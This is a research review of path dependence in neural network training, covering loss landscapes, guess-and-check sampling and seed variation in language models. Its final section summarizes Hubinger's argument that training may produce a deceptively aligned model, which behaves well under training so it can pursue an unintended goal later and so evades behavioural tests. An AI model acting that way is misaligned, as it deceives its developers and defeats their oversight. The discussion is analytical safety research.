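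A layer with 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings, so two independent runs will practically never arrive at the same one. Entezari and colleagues (2022) proposed that these differences in ordering account for many of the barriers between separately trained networks. Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's, and this reordering can bring independently trained networks into the same basin.

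Reordering the units didn't reduce the barriers in Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments. The two networks began with almost identical weights, so their units were less likely to have swapped roles. The networks' internal features also differed, more so where the barrier was higher. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks probably learned different functions, though the matching algorithm doesn't always find the best ordering.

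Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them can still be connected by a curved path of low loss. In the product model, a run can move from (4, 1) to (1, 4) along the curve ab = 4 without any rise in loss. Experiments from 2018 onwards found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks, and Kwok and colleagues note that most or all minima may be connected in this way. The two-phase theorem describes weight decay moving a network along such a curve. A straight-line barrier between a memorizing solution and a generalizing one would therefore not rule out training moving from one to the other.

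Sometimes, however, networks in separate basins do follow different rules. Juneja and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of a pretrained language model on the same data and found that randomness in training could lead them to different basins. On sentences designed to reveal how the models reached their answers, models in one basin relied mainly on which words appeared, regardless of order, while those in another relied on syntax. The arithmetic transformers of Zhang, Lin and colleagues differed in a similar way on their unseen pair. Researchers can't detect such a difference from the barrier alone, so they have to test the networks on inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers.

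### Guess-and-check

Chiang and colleagues separated the landscape from the path that training takes through it by sampling networks instead of training them. Their method, guess-and-check, redraws all the weights at random until the network fits every training example. They then use new data to test the networks found this way.

The volume hypothesis holds that generalizing solutions fill far more of the weight space than memorizing ones. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the usual argument for this depends on flatness. Flat minima occupy more volume, and researchers often expect them to generalize better. In many dimensions, small differences in width produce very large differences in volume. In a network with 10,000 weights, a basin that is 1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³ times the volume.

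Simple functions can also dominate just because many different weight settings compute them. Suppose that one random draw in 1,000 computes the correct function, and that every other draw labels the training examples as if by tossing a coin:

| Training examples | Chance that a coin-tossing network fits them | Share of fitting networks with the correct function |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3% |
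| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 51% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

In this example, about ten training examples are enough to make the correct function as common as all the lucky fits combined. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the function's rarity, so a function a thousand times rarer would need about ten more. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a general version of this argument. The argument depends on the correct function being common among random draws, which the architecture and the way the weights are drawn must ensure.

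Some evidence for the landscape's importance predates guess-and-check. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, an image network generalized far better than a linear model under all 13 training methods tested, which suggested that the optimizer was not the main cause of the difference.

In the experiments described in the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given between 2 and 32 training examples. The same network could fit its training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images, so very bad solutions existed. The random draws did not produce such solutions, and the networks that fit the training images had test accuracy similar to that of networks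 trained with SGD.

The training sets had to be tiny, because a network that guesses at random fits 32 binary labels about once in 4.3 billion tries. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used search methods that change an existing network in small steps without using gradients. The resulting networks also generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because such a search follows a path from a starting point, as gradient descent does.

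Zhang (2022), *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, directly estimated volumes of weight space for a small network for separating points on a spiral. Among weights that fit the training data, networks with very high test accuracy occupied the largest volume, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often random sampling and SGD arrive at each particular function. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. Discarding every function that doesn't fit the training set S and rescaling the rest gives the Bayesian posterior:

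P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. Guess-and-check draws functions with exactly these probabilities. The other quantity, P_SGD(f|S), is the share of SGD runs from different random starts that end at f.

The two probabilities correlated closely across several standard networks and datasets, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the total probability in both cases. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of networks' preference for simple functions, and that the choice of optimizer has a smaller effect. However, the estimates of P_B relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, so they may not be accurate for real ones.

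*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) took this approach further with Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to a set of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, most of them with no simple description. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so if training picked evenly among those that fit the data, the network would almost always memorize. The paper found that random networks favor simple functions: the probability of getting a particular function falls with its complexity as fast as the number of functions grows, so the two effects cancel. By combining this preference with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, the paper accurately predicted which functions SGD would find.

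They also varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions by moving networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Closer to the chaotic regime, the bias was weaker and the networks generalized worse. In some architectures, larger random weights are enough to make a network chaotic. The starting scale can therefore still matter under the volume argument, because it can change which functions are common among random draws.

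Even if P_SGD and P_B matched perfectly, the start could still influence a single run. Suppose that 90% of random starts lead to one function and 10% to another, and that the posterior also gives these functions 90% and 10%. The match is then exact, yet each run's start may completely determine its result. The comparison averages over random starts, and a random-label start has practically no weight in that average.

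### How the weights are drawn

Critics of the guess-and-check experiments have focused on the choice of weights. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that the result comes from the network's parametrization, the way its weights determine its function, rather than from the loss. The researchers could reproduce the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they designed to have no preference for simple functions. They argue that bad solutions with low loss exist, but that uniform random sampling is unlikely to find them. A random-label start is a deliberate way to reach such solutions, so their rarity doesn't show how long training stays there.

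Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD's accuracy in this comparison depended on the size of its starting weights. They repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method, trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. When SGD started from weights of a standard, smaller size, its accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

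The reason is that, as in shrink-and-perturb, scaling the weights of a simple ReLU network changes its confidence but not its predicted classes, so it affects SGD but not guess-and-check. In a five-layer network without bias terms, dividing every weight by 5 reduces a margin of 20 to 0.0064 and steepens the slope of the cross-entropy loss from about 0.000000002 to about 0.5. SGD that started from large weights therefore nearly stopped as soon as it fitted the 16 images, even if the boundary between the classes was close to them. Das and colleagues later found a similar dependence on starting scale, which they call initialization memory, in larger image networks.

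The two groups also disagree about which networks to compare. Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses, after normalizing the weights so that scale alone couldn't lower the loss. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without matching losses, because most of the randomly drawn networks had higher losses. Their result therefore applies to networks with similar normalized losses, not to a typical randomly drawn network that fits the training data. Peleg and Hein found that, from a standard start, SGD did better even among networks with similar normalized losses.

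### Whether more data closes the gap

Pakman and colleagues tested whether the advantage of gradient descent depends on the size of the training set. They used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so that they could count weight settings instead of measuring volumes. Guess-and-check would have taken far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics:

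1. Randomly flip a few weights and measure the training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the flip more readily if it leads to a combination of accuracies that the current estimates count as rare.
3. Raise the estimated number of networks with the current combination.
4. Repeat with ever smaller corrections until the walk visits all combinations about equally often.

The final estimates give the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. The largest run took 645 hours. For the smallest network, with about 76,000 weights, the results on the ten classes of MNIST were:

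| Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, for all three architectures and on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. With larger training sets, test accuracies also clustered more tightly around the most common value. Pakman and colleagues think this can reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' examples, the most common solutions generalized about as well as those found by highly tuned SGD, or better.

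The trend is less clear than the table suggests. Most of the decline came between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, the gap to small-batch SGD grew slightly in three of the six cases. Part of the decline may also come from both methods approaching 100% accuracy. With 30 training images from MNIST, the random fits made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 they made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio fell. Nobody can yet run the same count on ordinary networks with 50,000 images, so we don't know whether the gap would disappear.

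### Width and depth

If the architecture alone explained generalization, changing its size should have the same effect on networks trained with SGD as on random fits (randomly drawn networks that fit the training set). Peleg and Hein found this for depth but not for width. Wider networks generalized better after SGD, but the accuracy of random fits and the chance of drawing one stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Added depth made random fits generalize worse, and SGD-trained networks generalized worse or equally well, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for very small training sets.

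Results differ in other settings. In Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, random fits usually improved slightly with width. For matrix factorization, which fills in missing entries in a table, a 2025 proof shows that guess-and-check generalizes worse as the factors become wider, and so does worse than gradient descent. The same work proves that guess-and-check generalizes better with more factors, the opposite of the depth effect in Peleg and Hein's image networks. The volume hypothesis can therefore hold for one architecture and fail for another, even when both have many perfect fits.

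### Starting SGD from a random fit

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted all the training images. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from a standard random start. This suggests that training does not always stay near the closest perfect fit, because test accuracy should otherwise have changed little.

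This seems to conflict with the random-label experiments, where plain SGD ended at a poor solution and stayed there for hundreds of epochs. The results probably differ because the networks fitted their data by different margins. A randomly drawn network of standard scale usually classifies its training images correctly by only a small margin, so its cross-entropy loss is still high and SGD has strong gradients. Liu and colleagues' networks had trained for many epochs, until their losses, and therefore their gradients, were tiny.

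The starting networks also differed in what they had learned. Peleg and Hein's were random draws that happened to fit a handful of images, and they had not been trained to react to tiny differences between pictures. The networks' recovery shows that SGD can move away from a perfect fit without weight decay, momentum or augmentation, but it doesn't show that SGD could move away from a perfect fit to 50,000 wrong labels.

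## Language models that differ only in their random seed

Language models trained with different random seeds reach almost the same loss and usually get similar benchmark scores. But they can differ in their answers to individual questions, in the rule they apply to unfamiliar inputs, and in how well they generalize after fine-tuning. Changing either the initialization or the data order alone can produce these differences. In the one experiment that varied both in combination, neither predicted the result on its own. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models at least several hundred times smaller than the largest ones in use.

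### The design

Researchers train the same architecture several times on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Some studies use separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

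Most of the image experiments measured only test accuracy on one task. Researchers can compare language models in much more detail, because each model gives a probability for every possible next token in every context. They can also test the models on many tasks and fine-tune them on new ones, which may reveal differences that don't show up in the loss. The language models start from ordinary random draws, as in commercial training, rather than from deliberately bad starting points.

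These experiments can't show whether a model would leave a memorizing solution, because language models usually don't fit their training text perfectly. The experiments compare models that all do well on ordinary new text and test whether those models also behave alike on other kinds of input.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how much the seed changes the loss. They trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, with five runs for each row of this table:

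| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initialization and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initialization only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

A difference of 0.008 in the loss changes the probability of the correct token by about 0.8% on average. If initialization and data order had separate effects that added up, changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which suggests that either source of randomness alone is enough to cause most of the variation. But five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, so the differences among the three values may be due to chance.

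Models with nearly the same loss can make different predictions. Kim and colleagues showed this by averaging the logits of separately trained models. Averaging identical predictions would not lower the loss, but an average of three models had a lower loss than the researchers estimate a single model of unlimited size could reach on the same data. Varying either the initialization or the data order alone gave most of this improvement, and varying the data order helped more. When they averaged the models' weights instead, the merged models scored close to chance on benchmarks, as expected if the training runs had ended in different basins.

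Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced a larger set of runs in *PolyPythias*. They took five models with 14 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a public family of language models, and trained each nine more times with new seeds. Including the originals, there are 50 runs, each on about 300 billion tokens.

Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. The researchers called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, were outliers. Both had sudden spikes in their training loss that anyone watching it would have noticed, so they are not examples of a model that trains normally but generalizes differently.

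In the two runs, statistics of the weights, such as their norm, departed from the usual pattern long before benchmark scores fell. These statistics are of little use as an early warning, because final accuracy could not be predicted reliably until at least step 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Even the stable runs often disagreed on individual questions. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

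κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Two runs with the same score can therefore differ in many of the questions they get right.

### When runs converge and diverge

Agreement between seeds doesn't rise steadily during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two models with probabilities p and q is

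KL = Σ p(token) ln(p(token)/q(token))

It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Barely changes | Give every token about the same probability |
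| 16–256 | Rises sharply | Learn how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | Make better use of longer contexts |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models became better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. This can happen because there are many ways to predict text better than word frequencies alone allow. One run might first learn to use the previous word while another first learns to use the topic of the passage, so their predictions would improve in different places.

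Larger models returned to agreement faster. The smallest models agreed about as much after training as they had at random initialization, when they agreed only because none had learned anything. Agreement was high for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of", and lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models agreed less than the untrained ones had.

Tests of grammar show a similar pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on many grammatical constructions and found that results for most of them varied little between seeds. The few that varied more tended to be ones the models had learned less well. On one of these, average accuracy was 75.2%, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.177 on a learning score from 0 to 1.

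Fehlauer and colleagues changed initialization and data order together. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, using versions of the 160-million-weight model in which only one varied. They estimated how far each training example moved the weights towards their final values. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed relatively more later. This pattern was highly consistent across runs that differed only in their starting weights, and varied somewhat more across runs that differed only in data order. The comparison used three runs of each kind, and it describes training rather than how the finished models behave.

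### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy and colleagues reported in 2019 that copies of the language model BERT with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalized. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. A training set-up is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. The usual test on held-out data then can't show which of these models training has produced.

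Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a small example. They trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data:

- **Equal count:** accept a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** accept it only if every closing parenthesis also has an earlier opening one to match.

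Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". Only the equal-count rule accepts ")(", which isn't nested, and the researchers kept all such strings for the final test. The models had one, two or three layers and one of three strengths of weight decay. The researchers trained each combination of depth and weight decay 15 times, once for each pairing of five initializations and three data orders.

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the unfamiliar strings, most models fell into two groups, one following each rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and seed. One-layer models never learned nesting.

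Weight decay made the models more consistent, but the rule it favoured depended on the architecture. It pushed two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards equal count. The favoured solution also depended on the architecture in the sparse linear example, where weight decay led to the wrong one.

A third group of models classified the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. These models can't have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of those that should be rejected. All of them had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on data like their training data. Other one-layer models without weight decay often seemed to pass through the same stage before settling on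 equal count. If this explanation is right, a finished model can contain traces of its training history that no test on familiar data would detect.

The researchers found the same kind of split in 79 models that turned statements into questions. For "The dog that has barked can swim", one rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Has the dog that barked can swim?" The other moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that has barked swim?" Both rules fit the training sentences, and some models learned the first rule while others learned the second.

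*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, along with related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. All five models, each trained with a different seed, added well within the training range, but only some added longer numbers well. The paper attributes this variation entirely to initialization because every run used the same dataset. However, accuracy on the longer numbers also fluctuated considerably within a single run, so whether a seed appears to succeed depends partly on when training stops.

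### A lottery for fine-tuning

Seeds can also affect what a model learns later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements from geometric tasks about 5,175 cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The statements never included the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer their locations from the relations between them.

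The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. Answers within 10° counted as correct. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, but the test questions mixed the two groups. A model that had placed all the cities on one map during pretraining should be able to answer the mixed questions.

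The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, half of the models scored at least 89% on new examples with cities from a single region, but accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 scored 20.5% or less on mixed examples, and only 15 reached 30%. Yang and Park count scores below 20.5% as no generalization. These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in fine-tuning, so the final models may be somewhat less accurate.

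Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would succeed. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the best 15. To remove the remaining differences in loss, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy on mixed examples still ranged from 8% to 45%.

The pretraining seed affected accuracy more than the fine-tuning seed did. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation.

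Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning used a small step size, starting at 0.0002, and a small weight-decay coefficient, 0.01. If the step size fell steadily to zero over the 33,000 steps, the weight-decay clock of Das and colleagues would reach only about 0.03. If that clock applies to transformers, fine-tuning could erase little of what pretraining had left in the weights. Larger steps or stronger weight decay might reduce the differences between seeds, much as larger steps often close the warm-start gap.

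### Crossing initializations with data orders

To find out whether good results came from lucky starting weights or a lucky data order, Yang and Park took ten of their seeds and combined every initialization with every data order. This gave 100 models, 90 of which used new combinations. The researchers pretrained and fine-tuned each one in full.

Neither the initialization nor the data order alone explained the results. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with the average score of its initialization under other data orders (−0.12) or of its data order under other initializations (0.02). The best original seed lost its advantage when the two were separated. Its initialization averaged only 15% with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other initializations. One new combination reached 36%, though the two seeds it came from had scored 30% and 25%.

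A good result in this experiment therefore seems to depend on how the starting weights and the data order interact, so looking for good starting weights alone would not have found a good seed. However, each combination had only one pretraining run, and a correlation across ten seeds would have to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of initialization alone.

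### Moving a representation from one run to another

Yang and Park believe the models differ in their representations of the cities, the internal values the network computes for each one. They first tested whether a good representation is enough by running a separate version of the experiment in which they fed each city's true coordinates into the model throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. When they assigned the same coordinates to the wrong cities, accuracy stayed at 17%.

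They then copied the representation of a successful model, the teacher, into models that had failed. The method has two stages:

1. Continue pretraining the failed model on ordinary statements, with an added penalty for differences between its fifth-layer values and the teacher's:

   L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

2. Fine-tune the model on the angle task with the penalty still in place.

Here h₅ stands for the values at the fifth of the six layers. For comparison, they also trained the failed models to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead of its internal values. The table gives accuracy on mixed examples for two failed models:

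| Treatment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 8% |
| Imitating the teacher's outputs | 7% | 7% |
| First stage only, then ordinary fine-tuning | 20%, falling to 13% | 10% |
| Both stages | 28% | 27% |

Imitating the outputs made the models agree with the teacher on 83–84% of tokens instead of 81%, but didn't help them generalize. So two models can produce similar text and still be very different starting points for further training.

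The third row suggests that the starting point alone doesn't decide whether a model generalizes. Both models started fine-tuning with the representation copied in the first stage, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most or all of its benefit. The representation helped only while the penalty preserved it. Even then, accuracy stayed well below the teacher's, which was at least 40%.

A related experiment regularized each model toward its own representation, updating that target from time to time, so that fine-tuning could change the representation only slowly. Many models then could no longer learn even the single-region task, where accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that did learn it tended to generalize. Without the restriction, models with a poor representation apparently fit the fine-tuning data by changing that representation. This kind of regularization therefore helps reveal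 which models started with a poor representation, but it doesn't fix the problem.

Some gaps in pretraining were hard to fill later. Yang and Park pretrained models on data that never linked the Americas with the rest of the world, and these models formed two separate maps. Further training on statements that supplied the missing links didn't merge the maps, and none of 25 runs then generalized on the angle task. Copying the representation of a model jointly pretrained on both regions raised accuracy from 8% to 32%.

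No one yet knows what makes a representation good. Simple measures of a representation's geometry barely correlated with the results. The best predictor was a linear probe trained to read the answer to the angle task from the model before fine-tuning, but it missed more than half of the best 15 models.

### The check on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the transfer with the ten public seeds of two Pythia models. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on statements about who lives in which city and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included the question of which country they live in. They tested the models on this question for the other 160, so a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

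After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy across the ten seeds ranged from 21% to 32% for the model with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for the one with 410 million. Chance was 5%. Copying a late layer from a strong seed raised the smaller model's weakest seed from 22% to 40%, while a control that used the model's own original values as the target reached only 26%. Copying an early layer did no better than the control in the smaller model. In the larger model, copying a late layer raised two weak seeds from 28% and 37% to around 50%.

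This supports the idea that seeds leave useful differences in the representations of real language models. But the researchers chose their strong seeds by how well they did when a penalty limited changes to the representation. One of these seeds had scored only 30% with ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range for models of its size. So the quality that transferred is not quite the same as doing well with ordinary fine-tuning.

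### Text that reveals the seed

A model's seed also leaves traces in the text it writes. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed. They had each model continue the openings of up to a million web pages, then used a classifier to identify which model had written each text. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

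On single texts, a classifier that used only word frequencies was right 44.5% of the time, and one based on a transformer was right 46.1% of the time. If the transformer's errors were independent and split evenly between the two wrong models, its most common answer over 300 texts from the same model would almost always be right.

When only the initialization differed, accuracy fell to 38.0% for word frequencies and 39.9% for the transformer. Changing only the data order affected word frequencies more, about as much as changing both. Both effects faded as Suzuki and colleagues extended training from 10 billion to a trillion tokens. The starting weights therefore influence the text less as training continues, but their influence is still detectable after an ordinary run.

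The traces remained after fine-tuning. When the three models were fine-tuned on the same instructions in the same order, the transformer could still tell them apart 40.8% of the time. It did about as well, at 40.3%, on copies of one pretrained model that were fine-tuned on the instructions in different orders.

The models differ mostly in how often they use particular words, and Suzuki and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to cause serious practical problems. The models also had nearly identical benchmark scores. A detectable fingerprint shows that two models differ, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

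### How small these models are

The city models have only about 1.6 million weights, judging by their dimensions, and the parentheses models have roughly 50,000 per layer. The largest PolyPythias model has 410 million. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion, nearly a thousand times as many. Training a model of that size ten times to compare seeds would be extremely expensive. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens per model, but didn't release the intermediate checkpoints, according to van der Wal and colleagues.

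Even among the small models, it is unclear how the effect of the seed changes with size. In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, the larger models came to agree more across seeds, which suggests that seeds might matter less at greater scale. But in Yang and Park's test on Pythia, the larger model varied more, with a range of 24 percentage points compared with 11 for the smaller one. The larger model's ten seeds include the two whose training went wrong, so those failures may partly explain its wider range.

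## What path dependence would mean for predicting a model's behaviour

A developer might predict a model's behaviour by testing it halfway through training, or by studying an earlier model trained in nearly the same way. Path dependence may make one of these methods more reliable and the other less. Recent experiments on language models show that text from pretraining can still influence a model's choices after alignment training, which teaches it to behave as its developers intend. But the text used last in training sometimes matters more than the text used first, and two models with the same test scores can change in different ways when given the same further training.

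### Two questions about prediction

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes maximum path dependence as one of two extremes. In this case, the circuits a network learns early differ from run to run and are never removed, so the final model depends on them. The model's general character changes little late in training. To predict which of two solutions training will reach, we would have to work out the order in which the network learns things.

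If path dependence is minimal, similar training recipes lead to the same behaviour regardless of what the network learns first. In this case, late training often replaces early circuits, as in grokking. A fixed rule, such as "the smallest circuit that does the job wins", might then be enough to predict the network's behaviour.

Hebbar and Hubinger reduce the topic to two questions. Does the half-trained model predict the final one? Does one run predict another with slightly different settings? At high path dependence the answers should be yes and no, and at low path dependence no and yes. But they doubt that the answers always go in opposite directions, and two other combinations are possible:

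| | Another run predicts the result | Another run doesn't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **The half-trained model predicts it** | Every run learns the same rule early and keeps it | Runs learn different rules early and keep them (high path dependence) |
| **The half-trained model doesn't predict it** | Every run replaces its early rule with the same later one (low path dependence) | Runs settle on different rules late in training |

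One model can also belong in different cells for different properties. In the seed experiments, one language model's loss predicted another's loss well, but did not predict which rule the other would apply to unfamiliar inputs. A commenter on the essay suggested this pattern, with low path dependence for loss and moderate to high path dependence for specific behaviours. Hebbar and Hubinger still guess, without offering proof, that a common factor underlies the various kinds of path dependence.

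### Early checks and late surprises

High path dependence would make early checks more useful. If researchers can identify a model's goals only while it is fairly simple, their findings will still hold once it is too complex to inspect, provided the goals persist. Early interventions could also have lasting effects, although Hebbar and Hubinger warn that training against bad behaviour midway might add only a "shallow patch" that later training removes.

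The disadvantage is that two companies could follow nearly the same procedure and get models with different dispositions, so one company's safety results might not apply to the other's model. This would be less of a problem if the small differences in procedure also damaged the model's abilities, because the developers would then notice them.

With low path dependence, one developer's results would apply to another's models, and researchers could reason about which solutions are simplest without following each step of training. But a late change could invalidate an earlier check. In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's hypothetical cases, a model develops one of two features, one of which is linked to safe behaviour. The feature looks stable until a new component forms near the end of training and destroys it, whichever of the two it was. Hebbar and Hubinger are especially concerned about efficient,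 general-purpose circuits that might form late and replace many earlier ones.

### The argument about deceptive alignment

Hubinger applied both assumptions to deceptive alignment in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers didn't intend, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. During training it acts just like a model that shares the developers' goal, so behavioural tests can't tell the two apart. The argument therefore depends on whether training is more likely to produce the deceptive model or the one that shares the developers' goal.

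Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model must fully understand what its developers want in order to do well. With high path dependence, he considers the following sequence the most likely:

1. The model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, a game-playing agent learns to go right because the coin is always at the right edge of the screen.
2. It learns more about the world, including the fact that it is in training.
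3. A small change turns one of the substitutes into a long-term goal.
4. The model now performs well as a means to that goal, so training has little reason to correct the goal.

Training could instead make the model's goal accurate. Hubinger thinks this takes longer, since each improvement to an almost correct goal adds little to performance, while step 3 adds a lot at once. The order matters because step 3 would bring no benefit if the goal became accurate before the model understood its training. Researchers might therefore prevent deception by inspecting and correcting the model's goals early, before it has any reason to hide them.

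With low path dependence, the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter, and Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. A model with the intended goal built in has to store a full description of that goal. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however simple, and use its general knowledge to work out what the developers want. So simplicity favours deception, especially when the intended goal is complex. Speed favours the model with the intended goal, which needs fewer steps of reasoning. Hubinger gives speed less weight because, in an experiment with translation models, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the worst test performance.

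He concludes that training will probably favour deception in both cases. He argues from plausible mechanisms and does not measure deception itself. He acknowledges that there are routes besides the ones he compares, that researchers poorly understand which models training tends to produce, and that the simplified version of the story is almost certainly false.

One objection to the simplicity argument is that a deceptive model also needs some way to find the training objective within its general knowledge and act on it, which may cancel much of its advantage in simplicity. Hubinger also argues that deceptive models are more numerous, because they can have almost any goal. But Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that training reaches some of the functions that fit the data more often than others, so we can't conclude much from the number of possible goals unless we also know how often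 training reaches each one.

Wheaton reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. He expects developers to pretrain powerful models on text and then train them to follow directions within ethical limits. He says deception would require four properties, including goal-directed behaviour, and considers it very unlikely to arise by default.

### Which runs count

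Other commenters questioned whether there is a single answer, since some training processes may be highly path dependent and others not, and developers can choose between them. Someone agreed in a reply that this choice is an important opportunity to intervene. The image experiments support the view that path dependence varies between training processes, because the influence of the starting point depended on the training recipe.

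Another exchange was about results that random starts almost never reach. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same behaviour. Picking out the exception takes about 50 bits of selection, or 50 yes-or-no choices, because 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. A simple change to training can be enough to do this. One commenter described a small ReLU network trained with an L1 penalty for about 100 steps and then without it. For at least 5,000 further steps, the boundary between its classes stayed different from that of a network that never had the penalty.

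The other commenter accepted that such nudges probably work but wouldn't call this path dependence, because ordinary training never takes that route. The two disagreed mainly about what to call it. Variation between ordinary runs shows what to expect if the training recipe stays the same, while nudges show what could happen if someone changes it. The random-label start is an extreme nudge.

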